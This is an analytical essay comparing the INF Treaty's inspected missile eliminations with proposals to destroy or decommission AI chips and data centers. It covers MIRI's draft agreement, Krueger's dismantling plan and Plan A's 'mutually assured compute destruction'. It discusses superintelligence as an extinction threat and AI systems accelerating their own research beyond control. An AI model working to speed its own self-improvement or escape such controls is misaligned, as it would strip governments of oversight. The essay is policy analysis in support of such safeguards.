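# The INF Treaty's missile elimination as a precedent for verified destruction of AI chips and data centers

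## The INF Treaty and the hardware behind advanced AI

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By May 1991 they had destroyed 2,692, and each country had sent inspectors to watch the other do it. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew.

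Some proposals for limiting advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would similarly have leading states destroy or decommission AI chips, the specialized processors used for the most capable AI systems, and the data centers that house them. Whether the missile treaty is a good guide depends on what the two superpowers gave up after 1987 and what a state would give up by scrapping a data center now.

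### How the treaty came about

The dispute began with the SS-20, a missile that the Soviet Union started to deploy in the second half of the 1970s to replace its older SS-4s and SS-5s. The older missiles carried one warhead each, while the SS-20 carried three and could send each to a separate target. Its crews could also move it quickly and hide it. Its range of about 5,000 kilometers covered Western Europe, the Middle East and, from bases in the eastern Soviet Union, most of Asia, according to the history in the U.S. State Department's *INF Treaty*.

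NATO, the Western military alliance, answered in December 1979 with a "dual track" decision. On one track, the United States would negotiate with Moscow to reduce such missiles. On the other, it would place 572 new missiles of its own in Western Europe from December 1983: 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles. (A ballistic missile follows an arc under gravity for most of its flight, while a cruise missile flies on wings like a small unmanned aircraft.)

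In November 1981 President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the American deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s. Moscow refused. It wanted no new American missiles in Europe and proposed a ceiling of 300 missiles and aircraft on each side, with British and French nuclear forces counting toward the Western total. Washington insisted on a strictly bilateral agreement with equal limits worldwide and effective verification. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983 as the first American missiles arrived, and the two sides held no INF talks in 1984.

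Negotiations resumed in March 1985. At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to a global ceiling of 100 INF warheads each, with none in Europe, and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive on-site inspection in principle. In February 1987 Moscow said it would sign an INF agreement separately from the wider arms talks, and in July Gorbachev agreed to eliminate both intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles everywhere. In August West Germany unilaterally declared that it would dismantle its 72 Pershing IA missiles, but it never joined the treaty.

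Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, six years after Reagan's first offer. For four of those years, the United States had been deploying missiles that it would now destroy. The treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988.

### What the treaty banned

The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Those with ranges up to 1,000 kilometers were classed as shorter-range and the rest as intermediate-range, and both are called INF missiles. The ban did not cover intercontinental missiles or missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft, so both countries kept their main nuclear arsenals.

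During ratification in the spring of 1988, the two governments confirmed that the ban covered missiles with any kind of warhead, whether nuclear, conventional or "exotic", as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *INF Treaty* explains. The rules classified missiles by type, so if either country had tested or deployed one missile of a type as a weapon, every missile of that type counted as a weapon. The range of a new ballistic missile was the greatest distance at which its owner had tested it, and the range of a new cruise missile was the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out.

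Existing missiles were simpler because negotiators listed them by name. The list caused at least one lasting grievance. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Soviets held that the SS-23 had never flown 500 kilometers in a test and was listed only because the United States insisted.

Each party also had to give up the launchers, support equipment and bases that went with the missiles, and neither could produce or flight-test INF missiles again. The agreement had four parts:

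- The treaty text contained the definitions, bans and deadlines and gave each side the right to inspect the other.
- The Memorandum of Understanding on data listed each side's missiles, launchers and sites by type, number and place.
- The Protocol on Elimination set out how to destroy each kind of item.
- The Protocol on Inspection set out how inspectors were to prepare and carry out their visits.

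In the treaty, "elimination" meant destroying an item by an agreed procedure, such as burning, crushing or cutting, which the other side had a right to observe.

### The missiles and the deadlines

The United States eliminated 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. The American figures below come from *INF Elimination Inspections*, a history of the U.S. agency that ran the inspections, and the Soviet figures come from a later part of the same history. The Federation of American Scientists hosts both parts.

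| Country | Missile | Class | Number eliminated | Year of last elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Pershing II | Intermediate-range ballistic | 234 | 1991 |
| United States | Ground-launched cruise missile (BGM-109G) | Intermediate-range cruise | 443 | 1991 |
| United States | Pershing IA | Shorter-range ballistic | 169 | 1989 |
| **United States, total** | | | **846** | |
| Soviet Union | SS-20 | Intermediate-range ballistic | 654 | 1991 |
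| Soviet Union | SS-4 | Intermediate-range ballistic | 149 | 1990 |
| Soviet Union | SS-5 | Intermediate-range ballistic | 6 | 1989 |
| Soviet Union | SSC-X-4 | Intermediate-range cruise, never deployed | 80 | 1988 |
| Soviet Union | SS-23 | Shorter-range ballistic | 239 | 1989 |
| Soviet Union | SS-12 | Shorter-range ballistic | 718 | 1989 |
| **Soviet Union, total** | | | **1,846** | |
| **Both countries** | | | **2,692** | |

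The Soviet Union gave up exactly 1,000 more missiles than the United States because it had more to begin with. Shorter-range missiles made up over half of the Soviet total. The Federation of American Scientists counts 5,349 items that the Soviet Union had to eliminate and more than 2,700 for the United States, including missiles, launchers, support equipment and structures.

Each country had 18 months from the treaty's entry into force, until the end of November 1989, to eliminate its shorter-range missiles, and had to move the deployed ones to elimination sites within the first 90 days. It had three years to eliminate its intermediate-range missiles. By the end of 29 months, its deployed intermediate-range missiles were limited to a total of 180 warheads, and its deployed and stored ones together to 200. These limits counted warheads rather than missiles, so an SS-20 counted as three and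 an American missile as one.

Both countries kept to the timetable. They finished destroying the shorter-range missiles about a month early and the rest in May 1991. The work went at a fairly even pace. The Soviet Union destroyed 192 SS-20s in the first treaty year, 262 in the second and the last 200 in the third.

### Chips, servers, clusters and data centers

An AI chip is a processor designed mainly for training or running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for computer graphics. Others are custom designs such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). An AI model consists largely of numbers, often hundreds of billions, and using it means repeatedly multiplying and adding them. An AI chip can do thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few.

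Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to a common unit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, uses the H100-equivalent in its database *AI Chip Sales*. One unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The conversion divides the number of 8-bit operations (calculations on short numbers) that a chip can perform per second by the figure for the H100. One of Google's TPUv7 chips equals about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The conversion relies on manufacturers' specifications, which can differ from performance in use.

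AI chips are installed in servers, computers that each hold several of them along with ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. Technicians stack servers in racks, and fast cables join the racks into a cluster, whose chips can all work on one job. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* describes a Huawei system that links 384 AI processors and 192 ordinary ones across 16 racks.

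A data center is the building, or group of buildings, that supplies such machines with power and cooling. Epoch AI treats neighboring buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator, usually with less than 10 kilometers between them. With its supporting equipment, a whole site typically draws about twice the rated maximum power of its chips.

### Training and inference

Training creates or changes a model. The chips run the model on a batch of data, measure its errors, adjust its numbers slightly to reduce them, and repeat this many times. The same chips can also do inference, which is the use of a finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program.

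Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes thousands of chips, partly because a single chip would take too long. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. At full speed, it would need about 1,600 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a round figure for a large model. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could in theory finish in six days, though a real run takes longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other.

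Memory is the other reason large models need many chips. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers fills about a terabyte even at one byte per number, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so engineers have to split the model across chips. Training takes several times more memory than storing the model. The Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a model of this size on 50,000 domestically made chips, and Cunningham sets out to test that claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

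The numbers may go much higher. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that, if trends held, the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Construction can lag behind such forecasts. The same article expected Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, to reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and in August of that year Epoch AI estimated that it had 1.1 million.

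Answering one user's question (inference) takes far less hardware than training a model, but a popular service answers millions of users at once, which also fills data centers. Owners can split a site between training and inference or switch chips from one to the other.

### Who makes and owns the chips

Five companies design most of the world's AI chips: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon in the United States, and Huawei in China. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's share of the computing capacity that the five shipped in the last quarter of 2025 at about 65.5 percent. Its figures give Google about 22 percent and Huawei about 3 percent. The American companies rely on contract manufacturers, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to fabricate their chips.

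A finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory stacked beside the processor, and a shortage of it limits Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028.

Ownership is also concentrated, though in different hands. The largest owners are "hyperscalers", companies that run data centers on a very large scale. Epoch AI estimates that five of them, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total. Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent, less than any of the leading American owners. The Chinese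 figure excludes smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The owner of a chip is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, rent nearly all their computing capacity. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. The hyperscalers also use chips for their own AI research and products such as search and advertising, and Epoch AI could not determine in *AI Chip Owners* which of these uses is the largest. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together probably used less than half.

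### The largest sites

The biggest data centers now draw as much electricity as a large city. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment. Colossus 2 followed with 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. These data center figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. About one in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

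Epoch AI ranks the Colossus 2 data center first by computing capacity. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owns the site and shares it with Anthropic and the software company Cursor. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates the site's cost at $35.8 billion and its capacity at 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The newer Nvidia processors there each count as about two and a half H100s, so the site has roughly 440,000 physical chips. Builders began clearing land in February 2025 and had the first 110,000 chips running by October. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts a large Chinese site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

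Any such ranking goes out of date quickly. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin that would more than double the current power record by 2028. Much of the world's AI hardware is also outside the sites that analysts track individually. The 86 data centers in Epoch AI's survey hold an estimated 44 percent of global AI computing capacity (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*, 2026).

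Colossus 2 alone contains more than 160 chips for every missile the two superpowers destroyed under the INF Treaty, and a company owns those chips and uses them for business. Does the missile record show that rival states could verifiably destroy AI hardware?

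## Proposals to destroy AI chips, and the argument from the missile precedent

Most proposals for limiting AI hardware by treaty would leave the chips intact and have inspectors check where they are and how their owners use them. A few writers want governments to scrap chips outright. Others want chips destroyed only if an agreement collapses.

### Four ways to limit chips

Governments could monitor how owners use AI chips, move the chips to known places, switch them off or destroy them. These measures differ most in what a country could do the day after it decided to break an agreement.

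| Measure | What happens to the chips | What a country could do the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored use | They keep running, and inspectors or devices check that owners do only permitted work | Start forbidden training on all of them |
| Consolidation | Owners move them into declared facilities | Start forbidden training, but at sites its rivals already know |
| Verified shutdown | They stay intact but powered off under inspection | Expel the inspectors and begin switching them back on |
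| Destruction | Owners wreck them by an agreed procedure that prevents restoration | Nothing with those chips; it would have to make or buy others |

Governments can combine these measures. Consolidating chips in declared buildings does not by itself change what they can compute, but inspectors could not watch chips scattered over thousands of sites. Shutdown and destruction are easy to confuse, because a data center stops drawing power in both cases and a satellite image of a cold building would not show whether the chips inside still work. Writers on AI also speak of "decommissioning" a data center, which can mean either shutdown or destruction.

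Monitoring use is the hardest of the four to verify. In a seminar talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) described the main methods under study. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI. One method is to build chips that report on their own work, but the country under inspection owns the chips and might tamper with them. Another is to slow the data links between groups of chips. This would make large training runs very inefficient, because each group works on different data and shares its adjustments to the model with the others after every step. Inference needs far less traffic and could continue. Inspectors could also take an owner's record of what the chips computed, repeat a small part of it on other machines and compare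 the results. Scher described all this research as early-stage and was unsure whether slow links would still hinder training if developers became better at training across them.

Destroying chips removes the need to check what they are computing, but it also gives up the useful work they could do. The published proposals differ mainly over whether the extra security is worth that loss.

### MIRI's draft agreement

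MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed draft, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks, could cause human extinction, so they propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop work toward it, possibly for decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

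The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Recent models were trained with well over 10²⁴ operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about four times that number.

To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the existing chips. The draft would then prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect companies and research institutes much more than individuals.

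An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, would give each country 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find and list all clusters above the limit and consolidate them in declared facilities. Chips would count as one cluster if they were in the same place, were connected by fast links or worked together on a job. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the limit. Owners could not split up a cluster to avoid the rule, and a country with too many sites for inspectors to cover would have to merge some of them.

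MIRI's draft agreement would move chips to declared sites, much as the INF Treaty set a 90-day deadline for moving missiles to elimination sites, where crews destroyed them. The chips, however, would then resume running existing AI models and doing whatever training the agreement allowed.

The annotations to the earlier version describe its numbers as best guesses, and the cluster limit has already changed. Scher gave it as eight H100-equivalents, rather than 16, in a talk in August 2025. By a rough calculation, 16 H100s running at full speed would need one to two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, depending on the number format, so a small unmonitored cluster could not quickly train a forbidden model from scratch. But the earlier version limits further training of an existing model to 10²³ operations, which the same chips could exceed in five to ten weeks.

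Better algorithms would also weaken any fixed limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall below one chip within three years to give the same protection, so the draft also bans some AI research. Such a ban would still be needed if chips were destroyed, because better algorithms would make the surviving computers more capable.

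### Why MIRI lets the chips survive

Scher and colleagues consider the objection that their plan is too lenient. As long as the chips exist, a country could leave the agreement and quickly try to build superintelligence, and the others would have little time to stop it. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if governments decommissioned both the existing chips and the industry that makes them.

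They chose the more permissive plan anyway. Their stated aim was to balance benefits and drawbacks, letting people keep using today's AI models safely while the coalition prevented the training of more dangerous ones. They expect that strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules will be enough, but concede that they may not have struck the best balance.

The "decade or more" figure is a judgment, not a calculated estimate. It also assumes that governments dismantle the chip industry, a much larger task than destroying existing chips. A country that destroyed its data centers but kept its chip factories could start replacing the chips whenever it chose.

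MIRI's choice also depends on acting early. Its draft mainly restricts training because Scher and colleagues believed that no existing model could cause a catastrophe just by being run. If someone trained such a model first, inspectors would have to control inference too, which Scher and colleagues say would take more invasive measures. Leaving the chips in service would then be harder to defend.

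### Proposals to scrap chips

Few authors argue for destruction as the main measure. The AI researcher David Krueger (2026) makes the clearest case in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, which proposes that governments get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that build them, under an international commitment that each country could check.

Krueger thinks this is feasible because making AI chips depends on so few companies. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, with lenses from the German company Zeiss. All three are in countries friendly to the United States. Most of the chips are in data centers, which are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. Governments could buy out the companies and pay people who hand in unaccounted-for chips, perhaps well above the market price. Krueger would also accept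 surveillance of people who had worked in the industry, to make sure they do not start again in secret.

Krueger thinks consumers would lose little except AI itself, since phones and laptops have improved only slightly in the past decade. That may be true, but AI is what the owners of these chips sell, and he does not estimate what the buyouts would cost. He expects the United States to be the main obstacle because it is so far ahead. He also thinks the plan becomes less effective as chips spread and the models that anyone can download improve. His main argument is that governments might otherwise respond to AI late, by bombing data centers or watching everyone who owns a computer.

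A more modest proposal, made in online discussions of AI policy, is for the United States and China each to destroy an agreed fraction of their chips once AI reaches a certain level of ability. Supporters admit that a well-run monitoring agreement would be better, since the chips could still be used for safety research or ordinary business. They propose destruction as a fallback because it is easier to verify. They think intelligence agencies could estimate a rival's stock to within about 5 percent, and that this would be accurate enough.

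Hidden chips matter more when the cut is larger. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips and hides 5,000 of them. If it destroys half of the chips it declares, it keeps 52,500 instead of the 50,000 it would have kept by declaring them all, or 5 percent too many. If it destroys 90 percent of the chips it declares, it keeps 14,500 instead of 10,000, or 45 percent too many.

Hidden chips also become more valuable as others are destroyed. A secret project with 100,000 chips could hardly overtake rivals that openly run millions, but it might if those rivals had scrapped nearly all of theirs. This is one of the better arguments for monitoring chips instead of destroying them. Supervised open projects can stay ahead of a cheat, while a country that has destroyed its hardware depends almost entirely on its inspectors and spies to detect cheating.

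### Destruction if the deal fails

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the two governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centers that each side can audit. AI companies continue to train and sell models there, within limits that the governments raise together.

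Under this plan the world would build many more chips, which would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that computing capacity would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The danger is that AI systems might take over AI research and improve themselves at increasing speed. By the scenario's own estimate, ten times as many chips would make this process about five times as fast. If the deal failed in 2033, the process could therefore run 25 times as fast as it would have without the deal.

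Their remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". American data centers would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones would be in Canada, within American reach. The chips would stop working unless the rival country kept sending them coded permission. If one side cheated, the other would withhold the permission and destroy the buildings. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, this threat covers only capacity built after the deal began. Forethought adds that countries would hold an amount equal to their earlier stock in "cold storage", out of their rivals' reach.

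Forethought doubts that a government would carry out a threat to destroy a cheating rival's data centers. If China caught the United States cheating, it could destroy the American data centers and expect to lose its own, or it could keep them and join the race. The losses from destruction would be immediate and certain, and they would extend beyond data centers, because the cheating country could rebuild quickly unless its rival also destroyed its chip factories and robots. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that hardware deliberately left open to attack might tempt a rival to strike first, or to destroy it after a false alarm.

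The missile eliminations are a weak precedent for this kind of destruction. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their own missiles, by agreement and on a schedule, whereas under Plan A one country would have to destroy another's property within days or hours, possibly while the owner defended it.

Forethought leans toward a different plan, in which governments ban new chip factories and new computing capacity from the start, because it argues that people will be very reluctant to destroy valuable hardware once they have it. The INF Treaty is a partial counterexample, because the United States agreed to scrap missiles it had recently deployed. But those missiles earned no money, and they belonged to the government that agreed to scrap them.

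### The argument from precedent

In his talk, Scher imagined two countries announcing that they would decommission a particular data center, as the United States and the Soviet Union once announced cuts to their nuclear arsenals. He argued that in both cases, each country would want to check that the other had done what it promised.

He was careful about how much to infer from history. Past treaties show that governments have done things somewhat like what he proposes, he said, and they do not show that it would be normal or easy. He listed several differences himself. Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies own most AI hardware. The same improvements that make AI more useful also make it more dangerous. Many people do not yet regard AI as a threat. The money at stake is also far greater: he contrasted a market of roughly $10 billion for the ozone-destroying chemicals that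 governments banned in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 with Nvidia's value of $4 trillion. (The comparison is loose, because it sets the size of a market against the value of a company.)

One difference, however, could make AI hardware easier to give up than missiles. A missile gives its owner an advantage over an enemy, but Scher believes that a superintelligence its makers could not control would kill them too. A government that shared this belief would lose much less by giving up the hardware. Otherwise, it would think it was surrendering an advantage, much as it would with missiles.

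The full argument from the INF Treaty to the destruction of AI chips needs six premises:

1. **A country can destroy the items irreversibly, and its rival can see that it has.** The two superpowers did this with their missiles. For chips, they would need a method that prevents repair and leaves no useful parts.
2. **Each side can count the other's stock.** The INF Treaty relied on lists that inspectors could check. According to Astral Codex Ten, the authors of Plan A think governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing AI chips.
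3. **Each side can watch new production.** Otherwise a country could replace what it destroys. Scher believes, speculatively, that about three factories in the world make the main processor part of all AI chips.
4. **The owners can bear the loss.** A missile in storage brings in no income. Companies use a data center such as Colossus 2 for business every day.
5. **Rivals can agree on unequal cuts.** The Soviet Union accepted larger cuts than the United States. If every owner of AI chips scrapped half its stock, the five largest American owners would lose roughly 14 times as much computing capacity as all Chinese companies together.
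6. **The result lasts long enough to matter.** The INF Treaty was in force for 31 years. Plan A needs an agreement to last for about a decade, while MIRI wants one that could last for several.

Plans that keep the chips running also rely on some of these premises. Inspectors must find a chip before they can monitor or destroy it, and an unmonitored factory would undermine either kind of agreement. Destroying the chips mainly changes how much their owners lose. MIRI's draft would also impose costs on industry, but companies could still earn money from the chips they kept.

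A precedent can support three claims about such an argument, and each needs different evidence. The weakest claim is that something is possible, which a single success can establish. The INF Treaty shows that two hostile nuclear powers can destroy whole classes of weapons under each other's inspection. The notes to the earlier version of MIRI's draft mention other cases, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which listed by name the ships its members had to scrap, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors monitor the destruction of stockpiles. None of these treaties proves that the same is possible for chips, because each of the six premises might hold for a missile or a warship but fail for a processor.

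Anyone arguing that an agreement is likely would have to consider the failures as well. People cite the INF Treaty because it succeeded, and even those negotiations broke down for a time. Other agreements ended sooner or were not replaced. Astral Codex Ten points out that the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear program barely survived two years, and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in 2026. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's writers, rates the breakdown of a deal as a greater risk than secret projects. The INF Treaty is a single favorable case, and its signatories gave up a small part of their arsenals.

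The third claim is that negotiators can copy a treaty's procedures. Whether they can depends more on the objects being destroyed than on the politics. Two governments could exchange lists of data centers much as they once exchanged lists of missile bases. A procedure that relies on a missile's size is harder to copy, because one person can carry several AI chips in a bag.

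## What counts as destruction, for a missile and for a chip

The INF Treaty's rules for destroying missiles, in the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987), had two aims. Inspectors had to be able to reliably establish the type and number of items a country was destroying, and the country had to be unable to restore them for any purpose the treaty banned. A procedure for AI chips would need the same two aims, because an owner could otherwise shred convincing fakes, or real chips that technicians could later repair, and give up nothing.

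### The destruction of an SS-20

The Soviet Union gave at least 30 days' notice of each round of eliminations, including the place and expected starting date. The United States gave 72 hours' notice before its inspectors arrived, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspection agency.

Before a missile reached the elimination site, its owner could remove the nuclear warhead device and the guidance elements, which steered it. The owner still had to destroy the rest of the front section, including the reentry vehicles (the casings that carry warheads back through the atmosphere).

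Immediately before destruction, an American inspector recorded the type and number of the items and could ask to see inside the launch canister, the tube that held the missile. In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie, then head of the American agency, described an inspection he led at Kapustin Yar, a test range in southern Russia. The canister was open at both ends, and his team measured the missile to confirm it was an SS-20.

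The Soviet crew could then blow up the missile in its canister or burn its rocket stages. At Kapustin Yar they used explosives. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Destroy 3 SS-20s With Huge Explosion* reports that in August 1988 the crew packed three missiles with nearly a ton of high explosive. The blast left a crater about 20 meters deep and 40 meters across. Ten American inspectors watched from six kilometers away, according to The Press' *SS-20 missiles blown up* (1988).

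The protocol also covered the pieces left by an explosion. The crew had to burn, crush, flatten or blow up any remaining fuel, nozzles and motor casings, and crush or flatten the front section and the instrument compartment. Lajoie said his inspectors had to go back to the site to check that nothing was left, even when the result was obvious from a distance. Finally, the Soviet representative and the American team leader confirmed in writing the types and number of items the crew had destroyed.

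### Joints, instruments and launches

The crews cut up the launchers, which were heavy trucks with a mechanism for raising and firing the missile, rather than blowing them up. The protocol specified where to cut. For an SS-20 launcher, they had to take the raising mechanism off the truck and cut each of its components into two roughly equal pieces "at locations that are not assembly joints". Mechanics could reassemble a launcher that had been separated at its joints, where the factory had bolted or pinned parts together, but if a part was cut through solid metal, the owner would have to make a new one.

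For the truck itself, the crew only had to cut at least 0.78 meters off the chassis behind the rear axle, and the owner could keep the rest. Soviet officials told the Los Angeles Times that they were working with a West German company to turn the launchers and transport vehicles into commercial cranes. American crews, by contrast, had to cut the chassis of a Pershing II launcher in two. The protocol had a separate procedure for each type of item, though the two governments could agree on a different method if it achieved the same result.

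The protocol also banned data-collecting instruments on any stage that a crew destroyed by burning. Engineers test a rocket motor by fitting it with sensors and firing it, so a country that had to burn hundreds of motors could otherwise have used them for a large test program. An inspector had to check for instruments and then keep the stage in sight until it had burned out.

In the first six months, each country could also destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them. The protocol allowed only one launch every six hours, banned using the missiles as targets for missile defenses, and prohibited the owner from collecting flight data except for unencrypted safety data. The Soviet Union launched 72 SS-20s. The United States launched none because of the cost and complexity, according to Lajoie. He also said that all 72 Soviet missiles went off on time and that the crews needed none of the spares.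 Both governments therefore learned something about the missile's reliability, despite the rules on data.

Crews demolished fixed structures, such as launcher shelters, where they stood. They also had to dig up or blow up the foundations. The ruins had to stay visible to "national technical means", the treaty's term for a country's own satellites and other remote sensors, for six months or until inspectors had visited.

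The one exception to physical destruction was that each country could put up to 15 missiles, 15 canisters and 15 launchers on permanent display, after removing the fuel and disabling the launch mechanisms. The other country had 60 days to inspect them. A missile on display is much easier to restore than one that has been blown up, but 15 missiles were too few for this to matter much.

### How the eliminations went

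The two countries used 12 elimination sites. The list below comes from the Federation of American Scientists, and the methods come from the protocol, Lajoie, and Harahan.

| Site | What crews destroyed there | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| Longhorn, Texas | All Pershing IA and some Pershing II missiles | Burning the motors, then crushing the casings |
| Pueblo, Colorado | Other Pershing II missiles and some launchers | Burning and crushing; cutting for launchers |
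| Davis-Monthan, Arizona | Cruise missiles and their launchers | Sawing and cutting |
| Hausen, West Germany | Pershing II launchers | Cutting |
| Kapustin Yar, Soviet Union | SS-20 missiles | Explosion |
| Chita and Kansk, Soviet Union | SS-20 missiles | Launching |
| Saryozek, Soviet Union | SS-12 and SS-23 missiles | Explosion |
| Sarny, Soviet Union | SS-20 launchers | Cutting |
| Stan'kovo, Soviet Union | SS-12 and SS-23 launchers | Cutting |
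| Lesnaya, Soviet Union | SS-4 and SS-5 missiles | Cutting |
| Jelgava, Soviet Union | SSC-X-4 cruise missiles and launchers | Cutting |

American crews bolted each Pershing motor to a stand, ignited it and crushed the empty casing. At Pueblo, the state health permit required a west wind of at least 4 miles per hour to carry the exhaust away from the city, and calm air delayed the first burn by 25 minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). Cruise missiles were simpler to destroy. Lajoie said the Air Force drained the fuel and sawed the missiles in half, usually working around the clock for a weekend while Soviet inspectors watched. At Hausen, engineers cut up launchers that had cost $830,000 each and sold them for scrap, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Under INF Treaty Terms, Starts Dismantling Launchers in W. Germany*.

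Sources disagree about when the destruction began. Harahan dates the first elimination to 22 July 1988, when the Soviet Union destroyed an SS-20 at Kapustin Yar, and cites a Soviet news agency report from that day. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Begin Destroying Missiles as Inspectors Watch* and a fact sheet hosted by the Federation of American Scientists date the start to 1 August, when the Soviet Union exploded four SS-12s at Saryozek. They probably use the later date because journalists attended the August event, while Soviet officials described the July one as a test explosion. The July date is better because an American team monitored that elimination too.

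Even earlier, in April 1988, Soviet media reported that the army had already blown up six SS-12s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). But the treaty was not yet in force and inspectors had no right to be there, so the Americans had only the Soviet Union's word for it.

The United States sent 129 teams to watch Soviet eliminations between 1988 and 1991. Soviet crews blew up the last SS-20s at Kapustin Yar on 12 May 1991, although one photograph caption in Harahan dates the crushing of two front sections there to 13 May. Crews at Sarny eliminated the last launchers and vehicles on 28 May, a few days before the deadline.

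### Which parts of a chip matter

An AI chip is an assembly of several parts. In an Nvidia H100, the logic die, a single piece of silicon of about 8 square centimeters, does the calculations. Five stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it hold the numbers it is working on. The die and memory sit on a thin layer of silicon wiring in one package. The package is soldered to a circuit board that supplies power, forming a module that plugs into a server. Other chips in the server, called switches, pass data between the modules.

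Destroying the logic die removes the ability to calculate, but the memory stacks could still be valuable to a company such as Huawei, which is short of them. The connections between chips matter for large jobs, but a processor without them can still do small ones alone. The board, power supplies and fans are easier to replace.

The rule about assembly joints therefore has to be adapted for chips. Unplugging a module from its server is clearly disassembly. So is removing a package from its board, because a workshop can heat the solder and attach the package to another board, as repairers do with consumer graphics cards. Even the memory stacks are joined to the layer beneath them by tiny solder connections. Recovering them intact would be difficult, and it is uncertain how many would survive, but a strict rule should assume that it is possible. An equivalent of the missile rule for chips would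 require a cut through the silicon of the logic die and of every memory stack.

### Shredding, crushing and melting

Crushing is quick, and a crack through the logic die ruins it because no workshop can rejoin the microscopic wires on either side. But a press may crack the die and leave a memory stack beside it intact. Drilling a hole through the center of the package may also leave memory intact.

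Shredding is safer if the pieces are small enough. A memory stack is about a centimeter across, so fragments of a few millimeters would leave no complete stack. Inspectors could check the size by sieving the debris. Smelting removes any remaining doubt that the chips are destroyed and recovers copper and gold, but afterward nobody can tell what went into the furnace. It is therefore best as a last step, after inspectors have identified the chips and watched the shredding.

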